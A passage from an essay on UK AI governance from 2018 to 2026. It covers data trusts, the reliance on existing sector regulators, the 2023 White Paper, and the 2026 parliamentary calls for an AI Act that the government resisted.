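- Sharing personal data needs a fresh legal justification unless people agreed to it when an organisation collected their data.
- The data may contain commercial secrets, including those of third parties.
- Somebody may own intellectual property rights in the data.
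- A data provider's existing contracts may forbid sharing.

A data trust gives one body the job of dealing with these obstacles. That could save effort when many organisations contribute data, but the obstacles would all remain.

In December 2020, twenty months after the pilots reported, the Lords follow-up report said that policy to safeguard the use of data, including data trusts, "must pick up pace". The government replied in February 2021, and its advisers on the AI Council returned to the subject in March.

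### From data trusts to the National Data Library

*Exploring Legal Mechanisms for Data Stewardship* (2021), a joint report by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Council, considered data trusts alongside data co-operatives and arrangements based on companies or contracts. It also covered the bottom-up data trusts that the pilots had left out. ML@CL's *Data Trusts Initiative* describes a Cambridge-based programme that supports people trying to put data trusts into practice. *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, from the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body, reports a survey by the ODI and the Aapti Institute of 45 practitioners and researchers, who gave their views on what data trusts were doing in practice and which ways of running them helped. GPAI's *Data Trusts in Climate* explored a data trust for cycling in London.

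Supporters can argue that the pilots succeeded indirectly, by helping people think about other ways to look after data. Pinsent Masons credited them with increasing interest among organisations in health, finance, food safety and energy. The firm had worked on the pilots and sells legal advice, so it was not neutral, but some later work fits its account. The Food Standards Agency's *Food Data Trust* proposed common rules for sharing data that stays with separate food businesses. In March 2021 the agency published legal advice that such a trust could begin simply as a contract between its members. This was close to Hall and Pesenti's original idea, which the ODI's definition had set aside.

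Working institutions offer weaker support for the claim of indirect success. UK Biobank, one of Hardinges's best examples, dates from 2006, more than a decade before the review. The pilots produced useful guidance on consultation, law and governance, and they showed where the case for a data trust was weak before anyone spent much money on one. But Hall and Pesenti had asked for "proven" frameworks, and four months of research could not prove one. Hancock shares responsibility for committing the government to the idea, but his successors decided how long to test it and what to do next.

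The Labour government that took office in 2024 has planned a National Data Library instead. *Governing in the Age of AI*, a proposal for the library from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, gives its purpose as quick, secure access to linked public-sector data. That purpose does not require independent trustees, though the library could appoint them. The library looks more like a replacement for data trusts than a version of them, and it deals with an easier part of the original problem. Ministers can press departments to share their data, but they have much less power over the food companies that had no time for the 2019 pilot.

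## Relying on existing regulators, from 2018 to 2026

The CDEI and the data trusts were new ideas, but ministers left the oversight of AI to existing regulators, including the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. This choice has lasted longer than any other that ministers made in Hancock's time. Governments of both main parties have kept to it, and as of December 2026 the UK still has no general law on AI.

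### The debate in 2018

Witnesses to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence disagreed about regulation. Some thought existing law was enough, some wanted new rules immediately, and others wanted the government to proceed in careful stages.

The Law Society saw "no obvious reason" why AI should need more legislation and preferred to wait until experience revealed any real gaps. Robert Fisher and six other computer scientists pointed out that most AI becomes part of a product or system, and that regulation and liability law already cover most of these products and systems.

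The witnesses who favoured a staged approach worried about acting too early. The law firm Kemp Little warned that detailed legislation could be almost out of date by the time Parliament passed it. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, wanted ministers to encourage ethical frameworks first, so that industry could regulate itself. It also wanted them to plan any legal rules carefully instead of rushing them through after an accident.

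The Foundation for Responsible Robotics wanted rules immediately, arguing that nobody could guarantee that an algorithm was unbiased and that people were already suffering injustice. The law firm Bristows made a commercial case for regulation, arguing that it builds trust. People board aeroplanes despite the inherent risk, partly because they know that aviation is strictly regulated. Hancock also thought that AI needed public trust, but he hoped to earn it with an advisory body.

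Few of the people who wanted regulation could tell the committee what the rules should be, while their opponents made more specific arguments. Chris Reed, a law professor, thought it impossible to write one set of rules for every kind of AI. Jerry Fishenden of the University of Surrey expected companies to stop calling their products "AI" if the label brought legal duties. Even campaigners disagreed about whether to create a new regulator. Big Brother Watch wanted an independent body to examine algorithms, while the Open Rights Group wanted existing regulators to learn about AI instead, because it feared a new body would overlap with them.

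The peers concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate", and that existing regulators were best placed to judge what their sectors needed. The government agreed in June 2018. Because a cross-party committee with a Liberal Democrat chair supported the light-touch approach, critics cannot fairly describe it as Hancock's personal enthusiasm.

The words "at this stage" mattered, though, because the committee asked the Office for AI and the CDEI to keep checking for gaps in regulation. It also warned that AI could place a substantial burden on regulators, and wanted the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, to advise on whether they had enough money.

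The main worry was the ICO. Elizabeth Denham, then the information commissioner, said that preparing for the new data protection law felt "a little like changing a tyre on a moving car". Hancock told the peers that she must have all the support she needed. The committee also welcomed the Budget's £10 million for regulators, but that money was meant to help new products reach the market rather than to fund investigations of products already in use.

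The peers were also relying on that new data protection law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the accompanying British bill, which they thought would meet many of their witnesses' concerns. Ministers added no law on AI in the year they brought in this demanding law on the data it uses. Parliament has since loosened part of that protection through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which gives organisations more freedom to let machines make significant decisions about people without human involvement.

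### The Lords look again in 2020

Carly Kind of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Lords follow-up inquiry in 2020 that self-regulation had not kept up with the technology. She also objected that the government was coming to equate innovation with less regulation. For anyone who had wanted to start with self-regulation and add legal rules later, her evidence implied that the time for those rules was closer.

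In their report that December, the peers still thought that cross-cutting regulation could not deal with the problems AI raised, and that regulators who knew their own sectors were better placed to find the gaps. They wanted the ICO to prepare training for other regulators' staff by July 2021. In 2018 they had asked who in the cabinet was responsible for AI, and they now proposed a cabinet committee on AI, whose first task would be to commission a five-year strategy. Two and a half years after Hancock left the digital brief, they were much less happy with the government's leadership than in 2018, but they had not changed their minds about legislation.

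By then the regulators had made uneven progress. According to *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023), the ICO was among the most active and produced a guide to auditing AI. In 2020 it joined the competition and communications regulators in a forum to coordinate their work on digital technology, and the financial regulator joined the following April. But the equalities regulator published no guidance on AI between 2018 and 2021, a serious omission because discrimination was one of the main harms people feared from algorithms. Sector-led regulation had made each regulator responsible for AI in its own field and largely let it decide how quickly to act.

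### A strategy and a White Paper

The AI Council, which advised the government, published an AI Roadmap in January 2021 with 16 recommendations, including a national strategy. Ministers published the ten-year National AI Strategy that September, building on the Sector Deal. They wanted to keep Britain's place as a "global AI superpower" and to have the world's "most trusted and pro-innovation" system of AI governance.

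The strategy said it was time to decide whether the sector-led approach was still the right one. Ministers were concerned that regulators' remits did not cover everything and that regulators might treat the same problem differently. But they put off the decision until a White Paper, a formal statement of policy, which appeared 18 months later, in March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

Ministers chose to keep the existing regulators and give them five common principles. AI should be safe, transparent and fair, somebody should be accountable for it, and people should be able to contest its decisions. The principles had no legal force, and regulators received no new enforcement powers. Ministers expected to legally require regulators to take account of the principles later, but feared that doing so too early would harm innovation.

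The White Paper dealt fairly well with Fishenden's point about labels. Ministers defined AI by two characteristics, adapting by learning and acting with some autonomy, so a company could not escape the definition by renaming a product. However, the principles imposed no duties on companies, so escaping the definition would not yet have gained them much.

Ministers also proposed a central team to keep a register of AI risks, look out for new ones and coordinate the regulators. The Lords had asked the Office for AI and the CDEI to do something similar in 2018, before the CDEI lost its promised statutory footing.

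Suppose an employer buys software to sift job applications, and the software marks down women because of a fault in a model another company built. Under the White Paper, the equalities regulator would consider whether the result was fair, and the ICO would consider how the employer had used the applicants' data. But ministers conceded that it was "not yet clear" how to divide responsibility along a chain like this one, which runs from the model's developer through the software firm to the employer. MPs and peers returned to this problem in 2026.

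Roberts and colleagues thought the sector-led approach had advantages. A system that helps doctors make high-risk decisions needs closer scrutiny than one that plans deliveries, and a specialist regulator can adjust its guidance without waiting for a new Act. They gave the example of national guidance for police forces on live facial recognition. The EU, by contrast, was already having to revise its draft AI Act to deal with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. But Roberts and colleagues added that guidance protects people only as well as the underlying law does.

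Roberts and colleagues mostly criticised how ministers were running the system. They argued that the approach risked being inconsistent, that ministers had given little detail about money for the new central team, and that ministers were weakening checks in the name of innovation. They wanted the existing regulators to have stronger powers, more capacity and better coordination.

They considered the risks greatest for general-purpose AI, where the objection is not only about funding. One chatbot may explain a tax form, a rash and a tenancy agreement to the same person. Several regulators might each have an interest in one of those answers, but none is responsible for the model that produced all three. In 2018 it was reasonable to assume that AI would arrive as many separate products, each with an obvious regulator, but that assumption became much weaker after ChatGPT.

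### How much of this goes back to 2018

Roberts and colleagues describe how ministers in 2023 kept to the course that the government had set in 2018. The AI Council, which helped bring about the 2021 strategy, was part of the deal that Hancock co-signed. But the Lords had written the position on regulation that the government adopted in 2018. Hancock's successors openly reopened the question in 2021 and could have chosen differently, so the decision to keep relying on existing regulators was theirs.

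Other similarities stem from Brexit. Roberts and colleagues trace the government's emphasis on growth through new technology to the period after the 2016 referendum, which covers all of Hancock's time on the digital brief. They also connect the White Paper with a wider preference after Brexit for "non-regulatory approaches". Hancock and the ministers of 2023 may therefore sound alike because they worked within the same economic policy, not because the later ministers followed him.

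Devolution also made a general AI law difficult. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland control much of their own health and education policy, while Westminster controls data protection. To pass something like the EU's AI Act, ministers would have had to base it on powers that Westminster kept, get the devolved governments' consent, or break the convention requiring it.

The policy also came to look more unusual as other countries changed theirs. No major economy had a general AI law in 2018, but by 2023 the EU, Canada and Brazil had all proposed one.

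### The law that Labour promised

Labour won the general election in July 2024 and promised in that month's King's Speech to legislate for developers of the most powerful AI models. The planned law was aimed at a handful of companies, so existing regulators would still have overseen most uses of AI. In evidence published by the UK Parliament in October 2025, a witness said the consultation on the bill had reportedly been delayed until the following year. The government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT.

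No bill had appeared by 14 September 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee had spent over a year examining whether existing law protects people from AI, and concluded that it does not. Its examples included software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason. People often do not know that a machine was involved, which makes it hard for them to complain.

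In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights explained that British law mostly applies when somebody uses an AI system, and that regulators cannot test a system before its release or block it. The committee also objected that large developers can pass legal liability to their customers, who have less money and know less about how the system works. Ministers had left this problem unresolved in 2023.

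The committee wanted an AI Act and a single regulator with power to punish companies. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) lists the committee's 20 recommendations. High-risk systems would need approval before anybody could sell or use them. Developers would have to check for harm in advance, and Parliament would ban some uses, including software that infers people's emotions. It would also ban AI powerful enough to escape human control, which goes well beyond anything witnesses proposed to the Lords in 2018. The chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, admitted that no country yet had an approach "fit for purpose".

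A single regulator would not necessarily solve the older problem of underfunding. At least 13 British regulators already have responsibilities for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. In February 2026 some of them told the same committee that legal powers alone would not be enough, and that they also wanted more funding and closer cooperation. The Lords had raised the question of regulators' resources eight years earlier. A new regulator with a small budget would have the same problem, although it would give the public a place to take complaints.

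*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, concentrated on the most advanced models and identified ten gaps. For example, the government cannot stop a model's release, and companies have no general duty to report dangerous incidents. The MPs also pointed out that the AI Security Institute's voluntary arrangements do not guarantee that it can test a new model before the public gets it. They wanted a law requiring developers to prevent harm.

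### A clause in the cyber bill

Ministers took some time to settle their position. On 23 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, wrote that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks to cover.

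In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan told MPs on 12 October that he was considering how to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as energy and drinking water. He wanted operators to report near misses and the government to learn from incidents, including any in which people lose control of an AI system. The government put forward an amendment to the bill on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and the detail will follow in secondary legislation, which ministers draft under powers in an Act.

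In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly. She argues that if a power company uses an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it is based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, make it test its models and penalise it for refusing. She also complains that the government introduced the clause so late that Parliament had perhaps one day to examine it.

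These two accounts are compatible, because a clause can have a modest purpose and still give ministers wide powers. Secondary legislation will determine how much of that power they use. Even on Smith's reading, the clause reaches developers through essential services, so it would do little for a job applicant or a prisoner. The business committee evidently did not think the clause filled the gap. A month after the amendment appeared, its MPs wrote that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance".

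### The case against a national law

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on the most advanced models and said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. Labour's 2024 promise of binding requirements had lapsed for the time being. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reported that Reynolds told the BBC Britain might lose access to the models if it legislated. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reported him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to disappear.

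Reynolds also said that Britain relies on sector-based oversight (EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026)). Hancock could have said the same in 2018, but the main argument for it has changed. The Lords thought then that a general law would be premature and that specialists understood their own sectors best. Reynolds argues that Britain depends on American companies and cannot risk putting them off. One group of researchers had made a related point to the Lords, that leading technology companies "can easily change jurisdiction", and concluded that Britain should work closely with the EU.

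Reynolds's worry is reasonable. Britain has no general-purpose AI developer, and officials fear that a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models. The institute recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours, and a government would want to know about such capabilities as early as possible.

But the evidence suggests that regulation has so far delayed models more than it has excluded them. Smith, who opposes the new clause, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK, compared with the US. In the EU, which does have an AI Act, the figure was 11%. These figures make a complete loss of access look unlikely, though a compulsory test before release might deter companies more than the EU's rules have.

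Reynolds's argument is also much narrower than the policy he was defending. An American developer has little reason to leave Britain because employers there must tell staff when software is assessing them, or because police need approval to scan faces. Ministers could legislate for those uses without regulating the developers of the most advanced models. This would meet part of the human rights committee's case, but not its demand that developers share the responsibility.

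Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee accepts that most leading developers are outside the country's legal reach, and it wants an international convention as well as domestic law. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), ministers hope to establish common safeguards through Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, before introducing any AI law at home.
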